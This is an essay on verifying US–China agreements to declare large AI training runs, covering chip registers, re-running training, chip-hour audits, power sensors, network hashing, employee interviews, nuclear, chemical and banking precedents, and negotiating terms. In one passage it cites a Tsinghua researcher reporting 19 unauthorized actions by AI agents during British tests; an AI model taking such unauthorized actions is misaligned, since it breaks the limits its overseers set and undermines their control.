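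The data center would then ask the Chinese authority whether the number is genuine. The data center already knows who is renting its chips and how many, and the check would reveal only that a notice exists, not what it contains. Beijing would give the other governments the details they have agreed to exchange, such as the size of the run and the month it began. Nobody outside China would see the model's design. If the startup rented from Amazon instead, Amazon would make the same check.

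Even with a receipt, other governments have to trust the startup to tell Beijing the truth and Beijing to pass it on. The data center's operator could spot a large understatement from its own bills, but Alibaba and ByteDance have their own data centers, where no outside company confirms what they report. If a Chinese startup rents from a Chinese cloud company, both answer to the government whose honesty is in question. Allison and Triolo left open how to handle developers from countries outside the agreement and did not say what a cloud company should do about a customer who has no receipt.

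*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could check each other even if one of them would spend billions of dollars on cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the job into smaller claims. A checker has to confirm that the declared run happened as described, that the same chips did no other large job in secret, and that the developer has no other large cluster. A developer could cheat if any one of these checks failed, so doing one very well doesn't make up for doing another badly.

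### An invented declaration

Suppose a Chinese developer reports a run at its own data center. The site has 20,000 chips, each capable of 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of the speed of an Nvidia H100. The developer says that they reached 35% of their peak speed over 100 days, which is 8,640,000 seconds:

20,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 0.35 × 8,640,000 ≈ 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

It declares one training run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The other way of calculating the total gives the same answer if the model has 100 billion active parameters and the developer trained it on 25 trillion tokens:

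6 × 100 × 10^9 × 25 × 10^12 = 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP

So the two figures agree, but the site could have performed another 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for an undeclared training run about as large as DeepSeek V4-Pro's. The developer says the rest of the chips were answering users' questions and running small experiments.

### Are the chips there?

The simplest check is to send inspectors to count the chips. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up a chip register and inspect a random sample of the chips in less than a year. The inspectors would compare serial numbers with the register and install cameras so that nobody could move the chips between visits.

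Inspectors can be fooled. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes how the scheme allegedly included fake servers for inspectors to find. The paper recommends that inspectors not only read the labels on machines but also test that they work. It also suggests letting an auditor direct a video tour remotely, which would be cheaper than a visit but which the paper rates as less effective.

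A chip can also help show its location. A server sends it a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other chip has. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometers of the server. An operator can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive sooner. However, anyone who extracted the key could have another machine answer in the chip's place. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* predicts that this method will be usable for catching smugglers within about a year, while Scher and Thiergart allow two to four years for a system that a hostile government would find hard to defeat.

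Neither method finds a data center that the developer never declared. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that finding undeclared sites is the first task to become impossible as thresholds fall, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. The paper estimates that satellites can reliably detect sites down to about 10 megawatts, whereas Epoch AI puts the limit at 100. But it also cites Epoch AI figures showing that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to a particular company. About 1.1 million of the rest are counted in China's total with no named owner.

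Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. To track chips made in China, though, foreign inspectors would need access to Chinese factories, and they would still have to find the chips that have already left those factories.

### Did the declared run happen?

While a model is training, its developer regularly saves copies of the parameters. A checker can pick two neighboring copies at random, take the data the developer used between them, and repeat that stretch of training to see whether the first copy ends up very close to the second. The checker does not have to repeat the whole run. If 5% of the stretches were falsely reported, 59 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

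For this, the checker needs the developer's code, data and weights, which are the developer's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest using a small "trusted cluster" that both sides guard. The checker supplies the chips and guards them against tampering. The developer controls the doors and cables and lets out only a short result, such as pass or fail. Both reports treat such a cluster as something governments still have to build, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Repeated training can also give slightly different numbers, especially on different hardware, so the checker may have to allow some margin, which a dishonest developer could try to exploit.

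### What did the other chips do?

Baker and colleagues call this problem compute accounting. The most practical unit is the chip-hour, one chip in use for one hour, which cloud companies already put on their bills. The example site had 48 million chip-hours over the 100 days. At 35% of peak speed, the declared run needed:

1.5 × 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600 × 0.35) ≈ 29.8 million chip-hours

The developer therefore has to explain another 18.2 million, equal to 7,600 chips running for the whole period.

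This check depends heavily on the 35% utilization figure. If the checker accepted a claim of 25%, the declared run would appear to need 41.7 million chip-hours. A developer that had really reached 35% could then hide nearly 12 million of them, enough for a secret run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP. But if the checker assumed 45%, an honest developer at 35% would be unable to account for 6.6 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues would assume a high figure and offer developers technical help to reach it. They acknowledge that this would transfer technology, and it is hard to imagine the US government helping a Chinese company use its chips more efficiently.

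Chip-hours are also a fairer test than FLOP, because chips that serve users often run far below the speed they reach in training. At 10% of peak, the remaining 18.2 million chip-hours would produce only 0.26 × 10^25 FLOP. A foreign official who expected 0.9 × 10^25, the most a developer could hide in those hours at 35% of peak, would suspect a developer that had done nothing wrong. The developer has to show what the hours were used for.

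Bills and computer logs are the obvious evidence, and auditors could compare them with the number of chips on site. Because the operator keeps these records itself, researchers have also looked for evidence that it can't make up. Electricity use is the most studied. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much computation an operator could hide behind a believable power reading. The energy a chip uses per operation varies, so the same reading is consistent with very different amounts of computation.

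They tested this on Nvidia's A100 chips and expressed the hidden work as a percentage of what the machine could do at full speed. In one test they hid 41%. In the worst case, a power reading could not rule out 116%, a figure that can exceed 100% because hidden work may use simpler operations than declared work. When they assumed further restrictions, including a checker who could re-run the declared work, the limit fell to 5.9%.

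At full speed, the example site could perform 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. If the A100 results applied there, 41% of that total would be 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice the declared run. Even 5.9% would be 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, a little more than DeepSeek-V3's training run. Power readings are therefore weak evidence alone but quite good when combined with re-running.

Sensors can also detect patterns instead of measuring totals. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded it for 23.4 hours. Software learned the current pattern of the permitted work and flagged anything different. It caught all 188 periods of hidden training in a continuous test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

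At that rate, 20,000 chips would produce about 55,000 false alarms a day. A real training run would probably set off thousands of sensors at once, so it might still stand out. But Kimpson used one chip and a very small model, and did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. The method also needs an untampered recording of the permitted work at the start. If the operator corrupts that recording, the monitor can miss training without any sign of failure.

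Scher and Thiergart prefer a physical limit on chips that a developer says are only serving users. The developer would connect them in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow links could carry text to and from users but not the constant updates that chips exchange when they train a large model together. The 7,600 chips in the example would make about 60 groups. Inspectors and cameras could check the cables without anyone having to see any code. However, the limit would hinder services that handle images or video, and new training methods that need less communication could make it useless. It's also a lot to ask of a company if the framework is only meant to count training runs.

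### Devices on the network and functions in the chip

Network devices could also copy a random sample of the data that servers send each other and compare it with the declared work. The most thorough version would require manufacturers to redesign hardware that sits next to the chips.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring only the connections between the data center and the outside world. A device would compute a hash of all the data that passes through. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes, but nobody can work backward from it to the data. The checker would receive only the hashes, and could later pick some of them and ask the developer to produce the original data inside a secure facility.

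The device would make it hard to get the finished model out of the building unnoticed, though it would not prevent secret training. The operator would have to store a lot of traffic, and inspectors would have to make sure the building had no other connection. The device is still only a design, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

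Chips could provide the most complete record by signing a certificate for each job. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the functions a treaty would need most are the least developed. It cites an estimate that building them would take 18 months to four years, and getting them into enough data centers would take another four years. Manufacturers often cannot repair a security flaw in a finished chip, so mistakes would be expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. Scher and Thiergart suggest sealing existing chips in a box with a simpler security processor, which they think engineers could design and test in under two years.

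### Asking the people who work there

Hundreds of people take part in a large training run. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed more than 1,200 to the first Gemini models. Baker and colleagues propose that companies regularly send relevant employees to an office that the checker controls. There, employees could say whether the parts of the declaration about their own work are true. Every visit would last the same amount of time so that an employer could not tell who had reported something.

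Interviewing employees needs no new technology, and it could reveal a false total, a second run or a hidden data center. But a government that wanted to cheat could give the secret work to a small, loyal group, and as AI does more of the engineering, fewer people need to know. In China, an engineer who told foreigners about a cluster might also break data or state-secrets laws. Beijing would have to permit employees to answer a narrow list of questions, and the employees would have to trust that permission.

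| Method | What it checks | When it could be ready | What it reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register and inspections | Chips at a declared site | Under a year | Chip types, numbers, address | Misses undeclared sites |
| Timed replies from chips | Rough location | One to four years | Little | Stolen keys |
| Re-running parts of a run | That the declared run is real | Once someone builds a trusted cluster | Little, if the cluster is secure | Needs hardware both sides trust |
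| Chip-hour accounts | Other work at the site | Now | Customers and efficiency | Relies on the operator's records |
| Power and current sensors | Hidden work | Laboratory tests so far | Possibly the model's design | Wide margins, or a dishonest first recording |
| Network devices | Hidden work or its results | Designs only | Little, if only hashes leave | Other connections |
| Functions inside chips | Everything the chip does | Five to eight years for wide use | Little, if the chip is secure | Depends on the chip's maker |
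| Whistleblowers | Any part of a declaration | Now, with legal protection | Whatever employees let slip | Loyal or frightened staff |

### What a foreign government needs to see

If the framework's threshold were 10^25 FLOP, other governments would need to know that the example run had begun, roughly how large it was, when it would end, and whether someone had accounted for the rest of the site. The developer could share most of the other figures only with the Chinese authority.

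| Item in the declaration | Chinese authority | Other governments |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the run, 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Exact figure | A range, such as 1 to 2 × 10^25 |
| Start and end | Dates | Months |
| Site's capacity at 35% of peak, 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes, if they want to check for missing work |
| 20,000 chips and their speed | Yes | Only if they inspect |
| Chip type, supplier and address | Yes | Only if they inspect |
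| 100 billion parameters, 25 trillion tokens | Yes | No |
| 18.2 million chip-hours of other work | Totals by type of work | Confirmation that the hours add up |
| Code, training data and weights | No | No, apart from a pass or fail from a trusted cluster |

The capacity figure would show other governments that the declared run left computing capacity for other work. Like any FLOP total, it would reveal little about the hardware, since it could come from 20,000 of these chips or from 8,000 H100s.

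The developer could also give other governments a hash of the full declaration on the first day, with a long random number added to the file so that nobody could work out the contents by guessing. The governments would learn nothing about the contents from the hash. But if they became suspicious a year later, the developer could show them the file in a secure room, and they could check it against the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it.

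With only these figures, however, other governments would have to trust the Chinese authority's chip count. If they sent their own inspectors, the inspectors would see and remember the chip types and the address. Baker and colleagues suggest a checking office staffed by citizens of third countries, or AI auditors whose memory the two sides could wipe. The AI auditor would protect secrets better, but both governments would have to trust whoever built it.

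### Whose hardware would both sides trust?

Arms inspectors usually have some equipment that they trust, but in AI, a Chinese developer and an American checker may each distrust the other's chips and firmware, the basic software stored inside a device. Washington would not rely on a certificate from a Huawei chip, because Huawei could have built in a way to falsify it. After the dispute over Nvidia's H20, Beijing would be just as wary of a reporting function in an American chip. A survey of ways to check a chip's design and manufacture, cited by Cankaya and colleagues, found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent.

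Monitoring that American companies add to their own chips also does not cover Chinese chips, which provide about half of the computing power inside China. Location reporting on Nvidia's next chips, for example, would not show where Huawei's Ascend chips are. Chinese manufacturers could add their own monitoring functions. Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the companies that have built or announced a form of confidential computing, which lets a chip work on data without showing it to the chip's operator. But an American checker would then have to trust Huawei's version.

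Re-running is awkward for both countries. American inspectors would ideally use Ascend chips to repeat a run done on Ascend chips, but a hidden flaw in the chips could then affect the check too. Chinese inspectors would want the latest Nvidia chips to repeat an American run, but US export controls are meant to keep those chips from them. The developer could convert its code for the inspectors' hardware, but the results would probably match less closely.

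Sensors outside the chip avoid part of this problem because they can measure any manufacturer's chips. Kimpson's method takes its first recording from the operator's own chips, so it does not rely on a detector trained on Nvidia hardware also working on Huawei's. Nobody seems to have tried it on a Huawei chip yet.

A sensor could still be used to spy. Kimpson and colleagues cite earlier studies in which observers worked out a model's design from a chip's magnetic emissions. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that both countries use the same simple device, with a published design that experts from both sides have examined. The raw readings would stay in the building, and inspectors would look at them there under the operator's supervision, as nuclear inspectors do.

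Each side would also take apart a random sample of the devices. If someone had tampered with five of 100 sensors, dismantling 50 would give a 97% chance of finding at least one of the five, provided the examiners could recognize the change. Two governments can afford to destroy 50 cheap sensors, but not half of the 20,000 AI chips in the example, which are also far harder to examine.

Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid shared processors by having each side rely on its own electronics. A passive splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light, gives the Chinese operator an exact copy of everything the device sends to the American checker. The operator can confirm that only the expected hashes are leaving, and the checker does not have to trust a Chinese chip to send them. Both sides have to trust the glass, but it has no firmware and is much easier to inspect than a processor.

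Publishing designs also helps cheats study the system. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that research on verification could guide evaders, but it also predicts that detailed proposals will make talks between governments more concrete. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing the design of the devices but keeping some of the tests secret.

Someone with enough money and skill can evade all of these checks, so whether they suffice depends on how much certainty a tracking framework needs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends equipment that shows when someone has interfered with it, like the seals that nuclear inspectors use, rather than equipment that nobody can interfere with. That standard seems reasonable for a register. Scher and Thiergart set a higher one because they were thinking of agreements that ban large training runs, under which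 one hidden run could give a country a decisive lead. A framework that bans nothing gives governments less reason to cheat and could start with chip counts, audits of chip-hours and interviews, which are possible now. But chip counts in China would show foreign inspectors the types and locations of chips, which is the information Chinese companies have most reason to hide. The sensors and network devices that might reveal less are still experiments or designs.

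## What would each side have to concede?

In the smallest worthwhile bargain, China would tell other governments about its large training runs, and the United States would promise not to use that information to cut off Chinese developers' supply of chips. Each would have trouble checking the other's promise. But China has let foreigners examine sensitive industries before, and the terms it accepted give some idea of what it might agree to.

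### Reactors, chemical plants and banks

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections in every member country except China and the four others that already had nuclear weapons. To make this less unfair, all five volunteered some civilian sites for inspection. China was the last to do so. The Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection* reported its offer in 1985, after the first inspection of Soviet sites. The inspection agreement took effect in September 1989, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

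Under its nuclear safeguards agreement with the IAEA, China lists the facilities it is willing to open, and the agency picks which ones to inspect, as Law.asia's *Voluntary offer, formulation of terms under IAEA safeguards* explains. The list excludes military sites. It has 30 facilities, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). But Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024) names only two under safeguards in 2022, a power reactor and an enrichment plant. China has also agreed to give the agency more information, but without the extra visits that the American agreement allows.

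Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA concluded that the material it had checked in all five countries that year stayed in peaceful use or was withdrawn from safeguards by the agreed procedure. In China, the IAEA checked material only at sites China had chosen to open.

China's record on voluntary reports is worse. Nine countries, including China, have agreed to declare their civilian plutonium every year. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) found that by March 2026 China had not filed for any year from 2017 to 2024. Its last declaration showed 40.9 kilograms of plutonium. The United States also skipped a year but then resumed filing.

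The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter and gives no country a privileged status. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, China ratified it in 1997, the year it took effect. Members must declare every plant that handles listed chemicals above set amounts, and many other large chemical plants. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons choose which of these to visit, usually at two to five days' notice, and most visits last one to four days. Plant operators can cover equipment and papers unrelated to the inspection, and the organisation restricts who may read confidential declarations.

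China has hosted hundreds of these inspections, but the US State Department has repeatedly declined to certify that China complies fully, citing research on drugs and toxins that could have military uses. The convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, but no government is known to have done so. A 1998 US law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad.

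The third precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the know-your-customer standards for banks. The G7 created it in 1989, and China joined in 2007. The task force sends a team to read a country's laws, question its officials and bankers, and judge whether the system works, but it never sees individual accounts. The International Monetary Fund led the evaluation of China that the task force published in 2019. Among other weaknesses, the team found that Chinese authorities often couldn't get reliable information on who ultimately owned a company. China opened its ownership register in 2024.

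Chinese banks report suspicious transactions to a Chinese agency. Most countries' agencies exchange such reports through a body called the Egmont Group. When outside evaluators visited, the Chinese agency had not joined the group and relied on separate agreements with individual countries. China had accepted common standards and an outside evaluation, but kept control over who received its reports.

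| | Nuclear | Chemical | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| What China declares | Civilian sites it chooses | All plants above set limits | Its laws and how it enforces them |
| Who checks | IAEA inspectors | International inspectors | Officials from other members and the IMF |
| How China protects secrets | Leaves military sites off the list | Covers up unrelated equipment, files confidential declarations | Keeps customers' files in China |
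| How China has complied | Well at listed sites; stopped reporting plutonium | Hundreds of inspections; US doubts about military research | Weak on company ownership, then built a register |

The banking model is the easiest to copy for AI because it needs no inspectors in data centers. However, it tests whether an authority is competent and would be unlikely to reveal that one was lying. The chemical model could reveal more, but it exposes the sites and equipment that Chinese developers most want to hide.

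### The terms

| Term | Who gives | Who gains | What could break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal duties for all developers | Both governments, which need new rules | Both, through advance notice of each other's runs | A new US president revokes the American rule |
| Reports stay with national authorities | Washington, which gives up direct reports on Chinese customers | Chinese developers | An authority lies or stops answering |
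| A neutral secretariat | Both, which let outsiders review their authorities | Smaller countries, and whichever side is honest | Disputes over staff and spying |
| No use of reports for sanctions or export controls | Mainly Washington | Chinese developers and the data centers that serve them | One suspicious license refusal |
| A threshold of 10^25 FLOP | Beijing, whose companies would have to report | Washington | Fear that the threshold will become a ceiling |
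| An exemption for military computing | Both, which accept a blind spot | Both armed forces | A frontier run at an exempt site |
| Access to chips | Washington | Chinese developers, Nvidia, cloud companies | Congress |

For both countries to have equal duties, the United States would first have to make its own developers give notice of training runs, which no federal rule now requires. An act of Congress would be a safer basis for that requirement than an executive order, which the next president can revoke.

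Beijing has its own reasons to want American reports. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) of Tsinghua University cites 19 unauthorized actions by agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during British tests. Beijing also has some experience with giving advance notice. According to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China warned the United States, Russia and others before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. Its only standing agreement to give such notice is with Russia.

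A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover almost no Chinese runs, while 10^25 would cover most of the big Chinese developers. Beijing could object to the lower threshold on the grounds that China has only about 9% of the world's AI chips on its territory. The ministry makes a similar argument about nuclear weapons, saying it is "not fair, reasonable, or realistic" to ask China to join disarmament talks with two countries whose arsenals are so much larger. One compromise would be to require a short notice above 10^25, giving only a size range and a month, and fuller reports above 10^26, the number in China's own draft export controls.

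The two governments would also need a way to revise the threshold. They could set it at a tenth of the largest known run, so that it rose with the technology. If Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP were the largest, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, above the estimated training compute of every Chinese model so far. China could then stay out of the register as long as it remained ten times behind in compute. A fixed number would cover more Chinese runs each year, so it suits Washington better. If the old number stayed in force until both sides agreed on a new one, neither could end the scheme by stalling.

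Developers may suspect that a reporting threshold will one day limit how much they can train, and they have some reason to. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would use FLOP thresholds and chip tracking to restrict training. A tracking agreement could state that crossing its threshold requires only a report, but governments could amend it later.

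### Who would hold and review the reports?

If reports stayed with national authorities, Washington would have to give up getting details of Chinese training runs directly from Amazon or Microsoft, as the 2024 cloud proposal promised. Beijing would have to name an office that answers foreign questions by a deadline. The deadline matters because Chinese officials once blocked American end-use checks for about two years by not scheduling them. If the office had 30 days to reply, and other governments could suspend their own reports when it missed the deadline, Beijing would lose information too by delaying.

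A small secretariat could maintain the form, record which governments had filed, and organize reviews like those in banking. Officials from countries such as Brazil, Japan and Singapore could spend two weeks at the Chinese authority and two at the American one, comparing a sample of declarations with cloud bills. Dong wants verification to be "continuous, independent and jointly designed", and objects that current safety standards come mainly from American institutions that assess American products. A jointly run review would answer that objection and give Washington its first outside look at how a Chinese regulator handles the declarations.

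The reviewers would be obvious targets for both countries' intelligence services. The IAEA lets a government reject individual inspectors, and both sides would surely insist on the same right. Either government could then reject every competent reviewer. This would be harder if the two governments approved a pool of reviewers in advance and the secretariat chose each team from it.

### Keeping reports away from export controls

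Washington would mainly have to promise not to use the reports when deciding on sanctions, licenses or import bans. This is a much smaller concession than lifting the export controls, because the Bureau of Industry and Security could keep all its rules and continue to investigate with customs records, satellite images and informants.

But chip controls and training reports concern the same customers. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) predicted in May that Washington would eventually have to restrict the cloud if it kept restricting China's access to frontier AI. Washington restricted the cloud in November. A data center that checked a Chinese startup's receipt for a training run could find it harder to claim ignorance under the November rule, so the agreement would have to bar the use of a receipt check as evidence of knowledge. The Bureau could still ask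 the data center for its own bills and ownership records.

Officials also can't forget a report they have read. If Beijing reported a run in Malaysia in March and the Bureau refused a license to a Malaysian data center in June, nobody in Beijing could tell whether the two were connected. Washington could reduce the suspicion by sending the reports to an office outside the Commerce Department and recording everyone who opens them. It could also let a reviewer confirm that the evidence came from outside the register whenever the Bureau refuses a license involving a company listed there. US intelligence agencies would hate this, because some of the evidence would come from them.

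The simplest protection is to send other governments only the short version of each report, without the site, supplier or chip type. American officials would then never have to ignore evidence of smuggling, which Congress would not let them do for long. China would need to accept a similar ban on passing American developers' figures to their Chinese competitors or using them to choose targets for its own sanctions.

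American law already has a strict rule of this kind. The Census Bureau may use people's answers only for statistics and can't give them to the police or the tax authority. But Congress suspended the protection in 1942, and the following year the bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area. A Chinese negotiator would be right to ask whether the United States would keep its promise in a crisis over Taiwan. Even if China then stopped sending reports, it could not take back those it had already sent.

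### Military computing

Neither government would list its military training runs. The UN's AI bodies exclude military uses, and the American and Chinese agreements with the IAEA leave out military nuclear work. Godek and Elmgren propose discussing military AI through existing defense channels, which seems the only realistic option.

A small exemption could hide a lot. If China exempted 5% of the roughly 1.8 million H100-equivalents on its territory, it would have 90,000 outside the register. In 90 days at 40% of peak speed, they could perform:

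90,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP

That is more than ten times the estimate for Kimi K3. The same 5% in the United States would be about 700,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP. So the exemption would leave each side enough compute for a secret frontier run, and would leave the United States more than China.

The two governments could narrow the gap by basing the exemption on how a model is used rather than where it was trained. A developer that trained a model at a military site would have to report the run before anyone outside the armed forces could use the model. This would not reveal purely military models, but it would stop a company from using a defense contract to keep its next commercial model out of the register.

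### What would Beijing want in return?

Beijing will probably ask for chips. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs argues that governments should not use non-proliferation as a "decoupling" tool, and Dong says terms such as "frontier threshold" have given export controls "a respectable name". Washington could most convincingly show that its concern is safety by selling or renting more chips to companies that submit to checks.

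Baker and colleagues suggest such a trade. US controls block harmless uses of chips along with military ones, partly because Washington can't see how chips are used after export. If it could verify their use, it might replace bans on whole countries with narrower rules, and American companies would earn more. For example, the Bureau could normally approve a Chinese company's request to rent up to 10,000 H100s abroad if the company reported its training runs and the operator let auditors see the bills. In 90 days, those chips could carry out a slightly larger run than the one that probably produced Kimi K3.

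That is why Washington would probably refuse, since its November rule requires a license for less than a tenth as many chips. US officials kept chip controls out of the talks when they proposed the incident channel in September, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a warning for Beijing, because joining it and making declarations did not free China from export controls. The treaty gives members a commercial advantage by barring them from selling some of the listed chemicals to countries outside it. But a group of mostly Western members still coordinates export controls on chemicals, including on sales to fellow members, and China has complained about this for decades.

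Beijing could ask for less, such as Chinese staff in the secretariat or money to help poorer countries set up authorities. It might also want its cyber defenders to have access to restricted American models. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* writes that Chinese officials sought access to Anthropic's Mythos and didn't get it. The US government would probably resist giving such access too, but a limited service for finding flaws in hospital or power-grid software would be a smaller concession than 10,000 chips.

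### Who should join first?

Allison and Triolo thought the United States could begin with a small group of allies and widen it later. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out a similar order for a US-led AI partnership, with "agreements with adversaries" as its fifth and last phase. Allies could test the form and correct mistakes before anyone had to negotiate with Beijing.

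China sometimes joins oversight systems late. In 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear sites to international inspection, and China's own agreement took effect 22 years later. China joined the Financial Action Task Force 18 years after it was founded. Delays like these would be far too long for AI. But China helped negotiate the chemical weapons convention, signed it on the day it opened in 1993, and has since accepted more intrusive inspections under it than under either of the other two arrangements. Three cases can't prove that early involvement was the reason, but they don't support presenting Beijing with a finished text.

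Starting with an agreement between Washington and Beijing would cover nearly all frontier developers. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, former US diplomat Kimmel warns that past talks turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or failed over unrelated issues. Asia Society says weak bureaucratic capacity may be a more immediate problem than mistrust. It notes that Beijing announced the new dialogue as a formal result of the May summit, while Washington issued no matching statement.

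The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests a more modest start, "AI safety in parallel", in which each country improves its own safety work and shares selected information about threats and testing with the other. This would be easier to agree on. It would not produce a register, but officials would get to know their counterparts and could settle on a common way to count FLOP.

**A modest worldwide register from the start** would let any government file a few facts about each large run, without inspections. This would suit countries that resent being left out, and China could join without appearing to give in to Washington. But a voluntary register is weak because China could stop filing, as it did with its plutonium declarations. China also stopped reporting to the UN's register of conventional arms in the late 1990s, because the United States had listed its weapons sales to Taiwan there, and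 did not resume until 2007. An AI register would face the same dispute the first time someone reported a training run at a data center in Taipei.

Starting with talks between Washington and Beijing looks best, provided they show the draft to countries such as Malaysia, where Chinese companies rent chips, before finalizing it. The allies-first approach is a reasonable fallback if the bilateral talks collapse, and it would work better if the allies left the threshold and the secretariat open for Beijing to negotiate.

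### The case for leaving China out

China might lie. The ChinaFile discussion cites critics who accuse Beijing of a long history of deception, from military communications to arms control, and the missing plutonium reports support their case. A false report could be worse than none if it persuaded other governments to stop looking. Dong answers that Cold War arms control relied on satellites, seismic monitoring and inspections rather than trust. But training runs are harder to inspect than missiles, so the better reply is that Washington would keep every source it has now and could use them to test a specific claim.

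Chinese scholars are doing some of the work on those tests. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Chinese and Western researchers review past cooperation and compare ways to check AI commitments (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity and that a practical arrangement will need more testing, as well as help from governments and companies.

China could also learn from American reports. If Beijing knew the month a large American run would end, its hackers would know when new weights would be available to steal. Reporting only the start date would reduce this risk, though a rival could still guess the end date. But the United States would learn from China's reports too. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports former US officials' view that even talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's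 advances and vulnerabilities.

Critics in the ChinaFile discussion expect Beijing to use engagement as a cover for complaints about export controls, and it almost certainly will complain. Washington can refuse. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that it did so in September and that the two governments still agreed to keep talking. The greater risk is that, once an agreement is in place and American officials rely on Chinese reports, Beijing could threaten to stop reporting whenever Washington tightens a chip rule. The United States should therefore never let the register replace its own intelligence.

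The most ambitious argument is that the United States could win without an agreement. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that democracies should form a coalition, secure the supply of chips, slow their adversaries' access to them, and then offer other countries a share of the benefits. The United States might then not need China's consent. The best Chinese models are already several months behind American ones, and the November rule may widen the gap.

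The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* replies that this kind of pressure risks a conflict and destroys any chance of a global framework for AI safety. The Center for American Progress argues that researchers need time to learn how to control advanced AI, and that the United States and China can create that time together. According to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI development. Amodei himself now favors verified commitments. A seven-month lead gives American developers at most seven months to slow down before a rival catches up, and they could use that time with more confidence if they knew what Chinese developers were training.
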